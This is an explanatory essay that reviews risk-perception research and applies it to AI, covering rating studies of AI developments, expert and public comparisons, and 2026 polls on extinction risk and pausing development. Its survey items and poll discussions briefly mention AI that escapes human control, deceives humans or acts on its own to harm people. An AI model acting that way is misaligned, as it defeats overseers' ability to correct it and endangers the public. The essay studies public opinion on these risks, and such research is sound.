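Starr thought that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. In the 1978 ratings, whether people took a risk voluntarily was almost uncorrelated with how risky it seemed (0.08). The rating studies did suggest that voluntariness affects which risks people accept, but only as one of several factors, along with familiarity, control, knowledge, catastrophic potential and fairness.

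These qualities are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Skiers choose to ski, enjoy it, have some control over the danger and bear most of the risk themselves. People who live near a chemical plant may have none of these advantages. If they object more to the plant than skiers do to skiing, lack of choice is only one possible reason.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, used regression to estimate how strongly each quality of a hazard is related to dread and perceived risk when the other qualities stay the same. Their data were average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities by 175 people. Taken alone, involuntariness went with more dread and more perceived risk, with standardised effects of 0.39 and 0.20. (An effect of 0.39 means that a hazard one standard deviation higher on involuntariness is 0.39 standard deviations higher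 on dread.) Once they included the other qualities, the effects shrank to −0.03 and −0.01. They suggested that voluntariness may stand in for something else, such as personal benefit or a fair match between those who bear the risk and those who gain.

They left control out of their model because they thought risk managers could do little about it, so their analysis can't show whether voluntariness is also a proxy for control. Fox-Glassman and Weber did include control. In their model, each step towards "involuntary" raised perceived risk by 10 points, but each step towards "controllable" raised it by 15, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Estimates based on nine overlapping qualities and only 30 hazards are fragile, so the first analysis, which is larger, deserves more weight.

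Flying shows that choice doesn't always prevent dread. The 2013 participants rated commercial aviation as a fairly voluntary risk, but one that the people exposed to it could not easily control. It came second of the 30 items on the dread dimension. Invented hazards would allow a better test, because researchers could vary choice and control separately. Slovic and colleagues proposed such experiments, but warned that some combinations might not exist in reality and would be hard to judge.

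Even a perfect test of this sort would leave part of the question open, because people could rate two risks as equal and still find only one of them acceptable. For example, an operation is no more likely to kill a patient if the surgeon doesn't ask first, but the patient could still find it unacceptable for that reason. Regressions that predict perceived risk would not detect this difference.

The evidence on the spread of benefits is also mixed. Gregory and Mendelsohn used a scale for whether the people who bear a risk also receive the benefits. A mismatch had no reliable effect on dread or perceived risk in their main analysis, but the mismatch had a moderate effect on both when they reduced each seven-point scale to three levels. In the main analysis, the threat to future generations predicted perceived risk most strongly, with about twice the effect of expected deaths. Expected deaths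 had almost no effect on dread.

However, people's concern for future generations may depend on whether the questionnaire asks about them. Slovic and colleagues cite a study by Earle and Lindell in which people described industrial hazards in their own words and none mentioned future generations. People may sincerely care about their descendants without having thought of them before a rating scale asked.

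### Benefits and the affect heuristic

Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that the more beneficial people thought a technology was, the less risky they tended to think it. This link depended on whether they viewed the technology favourably overall. In practice, however, dangerous technologies that remain in use tend to be useful, because people would ban or abandon those that did little good.

The 1978 and 2013 studies found no clear relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 items. Their design made a relationship harder to find, because each participant rated either the risks or the benefits. Dislike of pesticides could therefore raise a participant's risk rating or lower their benefit rating, but not both.

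Slovic and several colleagues explained the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit by an *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people rely on a quick feeling (affect) that something is good or bad. On this account, a person who dislikes nuclear power concludes from that feeling that it is risky and not very useful, without first estimating the risk of accidents.

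Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested the idea in 2000 with two experiments. In the first, they made some participants answer under time pressure, which limits analysis, and the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger. In the second, they gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who read only that its benefits were high often lowered their estimate of its risk. Some of them may have been inferring, for example, that regulators would not allow a very useful technology to remain dangerous, but that doesn't explain the effect of time pressure.

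This is a problem for the earlier simple model, in which a person weighs perceived benefit against perceived risk. Suppose Ruth reads that AI will cure several cancers. She now sees a greater benefit, so under the model she would accept a larger risk. But the good news may also lead her to cut her estimate of the danger from 10% to 5%, even though she read nothing about the danger. Both changes bring her closer to accepting AI.

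Gregory and Mendelsohn also found signs that people mix benefits into their risk ratings. Hazards that gave more personal pleasure received lower ratings for both dread and risk, and economic benefits had a smaller effect in the same direction. They concluded that a risk rating is partly a "net" rating of whether something leaves people better or worse off. An analyst who weighs such a rating against the benefits may therefore count the benefits twice.

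### Averages and individuals

Most of these studies average all participants' ratings before analysing them. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that this makes the psychometric model seem to explain individual people's views far better than it does.

Suppose a person's rating of a hazard is the sum of a view that everyone shares and a personal deviation, and that the variance of the deviations is three times that of the shared views. A perfect theory of the shared views would then explain only 25% of the variation in individual ratings. If a researcher averages the ratings of 75 people, the personal deviations mostly cancel out, and their variance falls by a factor of 75. The same theory now explains 96% of the variation in the averages, although it still doesn't explain why people disagree.

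Slovic and colleagues had already examined this using answers from 95 people. They first correlated average risk ratings with average ratings of each quality across 30 hazards. Then, for each hazard, they checked whether the people who rated it higher on a quality also rated it riskier.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Across hazards, using averages | Across people, mean of 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power only |
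|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Severity of a mishap | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Desire for less risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Based on squared correlations, dread explains 46% of the variation in perceived risk across hazards but only about 4% across people. Dread therefore helps explain why people in general think nuclear power is riskier than bicycles, but much less about why some people rate nuclear power as riskier than other people do.

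They gave several reasons to be cautious about the low figures. One person's ratings contain careless mistakes that averaging removes. People also use scales differently, so one person's 6 may express the same feeling as another's 4. And if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain differences between people, even if it makes all of them think nuclear power is risky. They also pointed to a study by Gardner and colleagues, who sought a wide range of opinion on nuclear power. Its 367 respondents included environmental campaigners, car wash workers and nuclear engineers, and many of the usual relationships did appear across individuals.

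More recent work gives a similar picture. Alrawad, Lutfi and colleagues (2022), in *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers*, surveyed phosphate miners in Jordan and Egypt about eight dangers of their work. Two dimensions accounted for 73.5% of the variation in the averaged ratings of the dangers' qualities. In regressions on individual answers, those quality ratings explained just over 35% of the variation in perceived risk, which is a respectable result for individuals. The gap between the two figures reflects more than averaging, because they measure different things.

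A regulator can reasonably use average ratings to learn which of 30 hazards will cause the most public alarm. But averages don't show what share of the population would accept a given risk, because averaging removes the disagreement between people.

The samples were also small and mostly local. The first study drew its participants from one liberal-leaning organisation in one American state, and the 2013 participants were paid online workers, 52% of them Democrats. Even so, the two studies ranked the hazards similarly, despite their different samples and the 35 years between them. The rank correlation was 0.83 for average risk ratings and 0.91 for average benefit ratings. Researchers have also used the approach in Norway, Hungary and Korea.

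The number of dimensions is less certain, because it depends on what researchers ask about. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic had 68 students rate 65 dangers to nature on 30 scales developed with focus groups, and found five factors. Voluntariness grouped with unknown risk among the miners, but about equally with both dimensions in the 2013 American ratings.

### Cultural theory and cultural cognition

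The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a rival explanation in 1982. According to their *cultural theory*, people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. Egalitarians worry about industrial hazards partly because they already blame large companies for inequality. Individualists play down the same hazards because they don't want governments to interfere with markets. Douglas and Wildavsky objected that psychometric researchers study how individuals think and ignore these social processes.

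Psychometric and cultural theories differ about what causes people to see a hazard as risky. Suppose Ruth distrusts large companies, Tom distrusts regulators, and Ruth rates AI higher than Tom does on both catastrophic potential and overall risk. A psychometric researcher would say she finds AI riskier because she thinks it has more catastrophic potential. A cultural theorist would say that their politics produced their ratings on both measures.

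Some of the psychometric results fit cultural theory rather well. In *Rating the Risks*, members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, rated hazards on the nine qualities much as League members did. But they ranked nuclear power eighth for risk, while League members ranked it first. If the two groups agreed about what nuclear power is like, something else must explain why they disagreed about its risk, and their values are an obvious candidate.

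Sjöberg found that survey measures of cultural theory explain only a small part of the differences between individuals, even less than the psychometric model does. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues have had more success explaining differences over politically divisive risks with a version called *cultural cognition*. They measure how far people favour hierarchy over equality and individual freedom over collective responsibility, and argue that people interpret evidence in ways that fit their group's values. In a 2012 study of climate change, people with the best scientific and numerical skills were the most divided along cultural lines. If that holds for other hazards, better information alone may not bring people's risk estimates together.

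Harry Otway, who had reanalysed Starr's data, and Kerry Thomas made a more cynical objection: that disputes about risk are often about whether the institutions making decisions are legitimate, and about who gets the benefits and who bears the hazards. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy without settling every question, and can be used to challenge political assumptions as well as to support them. But if Otway and Thomas are right, some people who say a nuclear plant should be 2.5 times safer will still oppose it even if engineers achieve this, because they mainly object to not being consulted before it was built.

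## Where AI falls on these dimensions

AI was not among the 30 activities and technologies in the 1978 questionnaire. Researchers have since adapted the method to AI, but most of their questions are about everyday uses and only a few are about catastrophe.

### Ratings of 71 possible developments

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate statements about what AI will do within ten years. The sample was meant to represent the adult population. The 71 statements ranged from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity", and each person rated a random 15, so about 230 people rated each statement. They judged how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall, which the paper calls its value. The paper converts these ratings from six-point scales to a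 range of −100 to +100.

On average, people thought the developments fairly likely (+13), risky (+35), of little use (−5) and negative (−20). These averages depend on the choice of statements, and a list with more statements about cures and fewer about wars would presumably have scored better.

People tended to rate riskier statements as less useful (the correlation was −0.52). In a regression that included both ratings, a statement rated 10 points riskier was about 5 points less positive at the same level of usefulness, and one rated 10 points more useful was about 7 points more positive at the same level of risk. Risk and usefulness together accounted for 96.5% of the differences in how positively people rated the statements. This figure is high partly because "useful" and "positive" are almost the same question (their correlation was 0.90) and because averaging removes most of the disagreement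 between people. How likely people thought a development was had no clear relationship with how positively they rated it.

The ratings of AI destroying humanity are odd. People gave it a personal risk rating of +42, the same as AI deciding who gets an important loan and well below AI supervising their private lives (+67). They also rated it as less useless (−29) than AI making art that sells for money (−38).

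Some people may have called extinction a low risk because they thought it unlikely. But when rating its value, they were told to assume that it had come true, and the average answer was still only −43. The average would be the same if 43% of people had chosen the most negative answer and the rest had answered at random. People did answer quickly, with half finishing the survey in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each rating.

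People also gave slightly negative values to AI increasing the wealth of many people (−10) and to AI increasing social justice (−9). They may have been rating AI in general rather than the outcome in each statement, as the affect heuristic would predict. If so, their general feeling about AI would lower their ratings of good outcomes and raise their ratings of terrible ones.

### Experts and the public

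*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the public's answers with those of 119 academic AI experts who were given the same statements. The team recruited the experts through its own networks and by emailing researchers who had recently published on AI. Most of the experts were in Germany, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. About 25 experts rated each statement.

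The experts thought the developments were more likely than the public did (+25 vs. +13), less risky (+19 vs. +35) and more useful (+15 vs. −5). Their average value rating was −4, compared with the public's −20. The table shows some of the more alarming statements.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
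| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −43 | −81 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 | 39 | 23 | −43 | −78 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −46 | −51 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 | −51 | −67 |

The experts thought extinction much less likely than the public did, but rated it far more negatively. (The paper's table of ratings shows this, although its text describes the public as more negative.) The difference in ratings is probably because the experts took more care to answer the question as worded, not because the public minds extinction less.

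The researchers also estimated how each group combined risk and benefit, using each person's average ratings. With the ratings written as fractions, so that 35 becomes 0.35, the results were:

public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Dividing the weight on risk by the weight on benefit gives a rough estimate of *b* in the simple model of acceptance described earlier. The estimate is 0.51 for the public and 0.31 for the experts, so the public gives risk more weight relative to benefit than the experts do.

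This difference in weights explains almost none of the gap in their overall views. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' formula gives −20, the same as the public's own value. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's formula gives about 0, slightly more favourable than the experts' own −4. The two groups disagree much more about how risky and how useful AI is than about how to weigh risk against benefit. Better evidence might narrow the gap if the disagreement is about facts, although ratings of risk also reflect people's values. The experts were academics, so their answers may not represent the views of people at frontier AI companies.

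### Germany and China

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the same statements to compare 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. Participants were recruited through personal contacts, so both groups were young and highly educated. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (+4 against +18) and more benefit (+22 against +7). Their average value was +20, compared with −12 for the Germans.

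The Chinese participants nevertheless gave risk more weight than the Germans did. They weighted risk (0.46) and benefit (0.48) about equally, while the Germans weighted benefit (0.72) about twice as heavily as risk (0.34). The Chinese group seems to have been more cautious about AI despite being less pessimistic about it.

This result is tentative because the samples were small and unrepresentative. The Germans in this study rated AI 16 points less risky than the 1,100 Germans in the national survey did, which is a larger difference than the 15 points between the German and Chinese participants. The ratings of single statements are even less reliable, since only about a dozen people in each country rated each one. The Germans rated the risk of a loss of human control at +70 and the Chinese rated it at +7, but replacing a few participants could have changed either figure a lot.

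### Dread and novelty

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) placed AI directly on the dread and unknown dimensions. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rated seven digital threats from 1 to 7 for overall risk and on nine other scales. The dread score averages five of those scales: how uncontrollable the harm is, how many people are exposed, how terrifying the risk is, how fatal it is, and how involuntary it is. The unknown score averages the other four: how delayed the effects are, how new the risk is, how little workers know about it, and how little experts know about it.

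| Threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had by far the highest score for unknown risk, but its dread score was in the middle and its overall risk rating was the second lowest. People who dreaded it more tended to rate it as riskier (correlation 0.47), but those who found it less familiar did not (−0.05).

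These ratings describe the tools that people use at work. The questionnaire defined generative AI as technology that produces text, images and video, and its examples included ChatGPT and DALL·E. A respondent could therefore give generative AI a moderate dread score and still dread an AI that escapes human control.

We can partly infer where an AI catastrophe would fall on the dread scales. Extinction is by definition fatal and kills many people at once, so it should get the highest scores on both scales. The psychometric questionnaires also asked whether people dread a hazard or have learned to live with it calmly. We can't infer that answer from the definition, because someone who thinks extinction is science fiction might feel quite calm about it.

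Novelty is harder to predict. Nuclear power came to seem less "unknown" between 1978 and 2013, and chatbots may do so faster because people use them every day. But using a chatbot doesn't teach people much about the chance that a future system will escape control. People could therefore come to rate "AI" as more familiar without understanding the catastrophic risk any better.

The evidence on knowledge and perceived risk is also mixed. In the German national survey, people who felt better prepared to understand and use AI saw slightly less risk in it (a correlation of −0.18). *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) found in a large Chinese survey that people who scored higher on AI literacy saw both more benefit and more risk.

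### Control and choice

People seem to care a great deal about human control of AI. When Brauner and colleagues asked the German public to choose the most important aim for governing AI, 45% chose human control and supervision, while transparency came second with 13%. On average, people also thought it somewhat likely that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, and rated this as riskier than extinction.

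When psychometric researchers ask about control, they usually mean whether the people exposed to a risk can avoid harm themselves. Human control of AI is different. If engineers at an AI company can reliably shut down its models, humans control the AI, but members of the public still have no control over their own exposure.

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) studied a less extreme loss of control in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*. In June 2025 they asked 488 people in Germany to read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each consult an AI about their dispute, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI mediates without a human judge. Respondents then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits of using AI outweighed the risks. The average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation, both slightly above the midpoint.

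This question comes closer to measuring acceptable risk than a rating of risk alone, because people had to weigh the risks against the benefits. But it had no stated alternative, so a respondent might have compared the AI's advice with a good lawyer's or with no advice at all. EU law classes AI mediation of this kind as high-risk and AI legal advice as lower-risk, but the average answers don't reflect this distinction.

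Many respondents explained their answers by discussing how involved humans should stay. Some rejected AI because it lacks empathy or judgment, while others would accept it if lawyers supervised it. The most common worry about AI mediation was mistakes by the AI, followed by the lack of a human element.

The scenario also shows how people can be exposed to AI without choosing it, since a tenant may have to respond to a complaint that the landlord's AI wrote. But the researchers didn't measure what difference choice makes. In the Italian study, researchers did ask about voluntariness, but they averaged the answers into the dread score, so the published results don't show how voluntary people thought the risk from generative AI was.

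Participants in a 2019 British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal felt powerless over AI's development and thought that governments and companies were driving it, according to Brauner and colleagues. That suggests people would rate an AI catastrophe as involuntary, but it doesn't show how much this would affect the risk they accept.

### Who benefits and whom people trust

The German public expected the gains from AI to be narrowly shared. On average, people thought that AI would destroy many jobs (+46) and was unlikely to create many (−31). They expected an elite to influence AI (+28) and thought it unlikely to increase social justice (−39) or the wealth of many people (−18). They were a little more hopeful that it would raise "our standard of living" (+12).

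Interviews in the United States found similar views. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Jensen and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts. Both groups raised concerns about profit-driven development and about AI making inequality worse.

None of these researchers asked whether people would accept a greater chance of catastrophe if the benefits were more widely shared.

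Trust matters because the Health and Safety Executive's definition of tolerating a risk includes confidence that someone is controlling it properly. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) measured this kind of trust by asking 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland whether they trusted information from AI providers, trusted the authorities to regulate AI, and expected the authorities to punish its misuse. Those who did tended to trust AI itself more, and people who trusted AI wanted it to do a larger share of 17 tasks, such as grading essays and diagnosing illnesses.

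The survey measured attitudes only once, so it can't show which came first. Trust in regulators may make people more comfortable with AI, but people who like AI may also think better of the companies and officials responsible for it. The questions also weren't about preventing a catastrophe. A person could trust the government to fine a company for misusing data but not to stop an AI from escaping control.

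In the legal study, people who considered AI systems trustworthy, fair and unbiased were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. Their opinion of the German legal system, their knowledge of AI and how often they used it made no reliable difference. All the factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in answers.

Ding and colleagues distinguished several kinds of trust in the technology itself, using face-to-face interviews conducted across 31 Chinese provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. People who believed that automated systems were benevolent saw less risk in AI (−0.20). Believing that the systems were competent had no clear effect, and people who were generally more inclined to trust automated systems saw slightly more risk (0.07). It makes sense that believing in AI's competence doesn't reassure people about catastrophe, because a more competent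 system would be more dangerous if its aims were harmful.

### Useful and risky at once

The Chinese respondents rated the benefits of AI at 4.97 out of 7 and its risks at 4.50, both above the midpoint of 4. These averages are compatible with the finding that people who see a technology as more beneficial tend to see it as less risky, because that finding is about differences between people or between technologies. Even if everyone rated AI above the midpoint on both, those who saw the most benefit could still see the least risk.

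Ding and colleagues asked people how acceptable they found 11 AI applications, including household robots, chatbots and financial algorithms. Surprisingly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more accepting of these applications (a correlation of 0.11). A small positive relationship remained after the researchers controlled for perceived benefits, trust and AI literacy, but it disappeared for the least-known applications.

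The researchers suggest that people may worry less about a risk when they believe the government has it under control. Some respondents may also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would raise their scores for both risk and acceptance. The main analysis left out more than a third of the 10,294 valid respondents because they answered "do not know" to key questions. Those who remained probably knew more about AI than the average person.

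The usual pattern, in which people who see more risk see less benefit, does appear elsewhere. Across individuals, the correlation between the perceived risk and perceived benefit of AI was −0.64 for the German public and −0.30 for the academic experts. The correlation may be weaker among experts because people who know more about a technology find it easier to see it as both useful and dangerous. Gabbiadini (2024) also found that perceived social risk and social value were opposing dimensions in how people see AI.

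### What a rating of "AI" can cover

Views of AI vary widely between tasks. On a scale from 0 (only humans) to 100 (only AI), the Swiss respondents put the best level of AI involvement at 67 for searching for information and 22 for delivering a court judgment. Almost a quarter wanted no AI in court judgments.

Risk only partly explains how much AI people want in a task. They wanted nearly the same amount, about 33, for diagnosing an illness and for composing a song, although they rated the risk from errors at 72 for the diagnosis and 25 for the song. They saw composing as much more subjective, which may explain why they wanted so little AI in it.

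Answers differ even among legal uses of AI. The German public gave a value of −43 to AI that "administers justice in legal matters", yet respondents in the legal study leaned slightly towards accepting AI mediation of a rental dispute. The German respondents judged a short phrase that might include sending people to prison, while those in the legal study read a detailed story about a tenant and a landlord. Discourse Data 4 Policy's *Threats of AI Scale* starts from a similar idea, that how threatening AI seems depends on what it does and where people use it.

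People's ratings of chatbots are a poor guide to how they would rate the risk of extinction from AI. When people in the early studies rated nuclear power, many of them had a disastrous accident in mind. Someone who rates "AI" after reading a definition that mentions ChatGPT may instead think of a wrong answer or a fake photograph.

For catastrophic scenarios, the German surveys and the comparison with China provide ratings of likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. Researchers have also asked people how plausible they find scenarios in which a highly intelligent AI deceives humans. But none of the psychometric studies described here had people rate extinction or a loss of human control on the full set of dread and unknown scales, so their positions relative to nuclear power are a guess. These studies also lack an equivalent of the 1978 adjustment factor, which would show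 how many times safer people think AI would have to be to be acceptable. Researchers could fill both gaps by asking the same people to rate chatbots, an AI-assisted biological attack and a loss of human control separately, alongside nuclear power and other familiar hazards.

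## Opinion polls on catastrophic AI risk

Pollsters have asked large samples of the public whether AI could destroy humanity, a question mostly missing from the rating studies. Most of the recent polls are American, and several took place in September 2026, when AI researchers' warnings were getting heavy news coverage.

According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the warnings began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, but President Trump dismissed the danger.

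### How many people fear extinction

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. It asked how great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The remaining 15% or so presumably weren't sure.

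Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported answers to a different question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the American adults polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reported a text-message survey of Australians that included a yes-or-no question about extinction. The table compares these polls with a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, as described by SmarterArticles.

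| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great a risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
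| Roy Morgan | 2–4 October 2025 | 3,543 Australian adults | Whether AI presents a risk of extinction in the next two decades | 25% yes |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. They probably do consider it possible, since people seldom worry about things they think are impossible, but their worry doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

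The American and Australian results probably differ partly because the questions covered different time periods. "Someday" has no time limit, while Roy Morgan asked only about the next 20 years. The Australians also had to answer yes or no. Even a one-in-a-million chance is literally "a risk", so many of the 75% who said no presumably meant that the risk was too small to matter.

The way pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. Roser compared five American surveys of general attitudes to AI and excluded polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. Careless or joking respondents can greatly inflate support for a view that few people sincerely hold. YouGov's panel is opt-in, and quick online polls like Public First's often rely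 on similar panels. The 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" may therefore be an overestimate, and the poll's stated margin of error of 2.2 points doesn't account for this kind of error. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers, so its result is better evidence that the fear is widespread.

People may also have different catastrophes in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A limit that covered only loss of control would leave out human misuse, which worries more people.

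### Pausing, slowing and racing

Public First also asked people to choose between pausing and continuing AI development. Some 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. About a fifth chose neither.

The first option combined support for a pause with the opinion that AI is already good enough. A person with an incurable disease might want a pause because she fears extinction, yet not think that AI is good enough already. The question also offered no option between pausing and continuing.

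When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% of respondents chose slowing the development of powerful AI systems and 30% chose stopping it until the systems' safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. It seems that many people who would choose a pause over carrying on would be content with a slowdown.

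The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

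Those questions left out what other countries would do. Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage, and people may accept more risk from American AI if they think the alternative is Chinese AI. Public First therefore also asked whether it would be acceptable for the United States to slow down, and possibly fall behind, to reduce the risk to humanity. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split, and that Trump voters in particular prioritized keeping a lead.

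A person can support a pause in the first question and reject it in the second without contradicting herself. If falling behind means another country builds equally dangerous AI a year later, an American pause might have large downsides and hardly reduce the risk. But the question doesn't specify what would happen after the United States fell behind, so respondents had to guess.

People seem to care less about the race with China than about safety when pollsters ask about the two separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this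 slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

It is also unclear whether people think AI helps the United States compete. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in April 2026, 38% said it helps American competitiveness and 32% said it hurts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from February and March in which only 5% of adults expected a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China" and 43% expected a negative one. Some respondents may have thought Annenberg was asking whether the rivalry would become more hostile.

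### Agreement across parties and countries

Concern is common among voters for both major American parties. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. About the same share of each group thought this was almost certain.

The parties differ more about what to do. Harris voters preferred pausing to continuing by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

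A majority of Republicans think AI development is too fast, even though a Republican president opposes slowing it. The national results are therefore unlikely to reflect only dislike of Trump.

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup measured feelings about AI in general, and someone who likes AI may still think it could cause a catastrophe. But if Jones is right that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on faster growth, people in poorer countries might accept a higher risk as well as feeling more positive.

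### Change since 2023

To show that opinion has changed, pollsters must ask the same question more than once. The Pew Research Center has the longest series on AI. It has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows its results alongside those from other repeated questions.

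| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI presents a risk of extinction within two decades (Roy Morgan) | 20% (2023) | 25% (October 2025) |
| AI creates more problems than it solves (Roy Morgan) | 57% (2023) | 65% (October 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
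| AI will have a negative effect on the US over ten years (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

Pew's figures rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and have hardly moved since, but other American surveys suggest that attitudes worsened again more recently. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who expect more harm than good from AI in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 31% the year before, according to Semafor. Gallup noted that attitudes had improved over the previous two years. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that the share of Americans who were angry about AI also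 rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Roy Morgan's question is the only one in this group about extinction. The increase from 20% to 25% is probably real, since the sampling error in the 2025 figure is only about 1.4 points either way. But the 2025 survey took place in Australia, almost a year before the September warnings.

It is therefore hard to say how much the warnings changed people's minds. SmarterArticles cites the 53% in YouGov's poll and treats the Politico result a year later as a sign that belief in extinction rose. But YouGov asked how *likely* AI was to destroy humanity, while Public First asked how great the *risk* was. Ruth, who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, could call it unlikely in the first poll and still call the risk moderate in the second. She would then move from the minority to the majority without changing her opinion.

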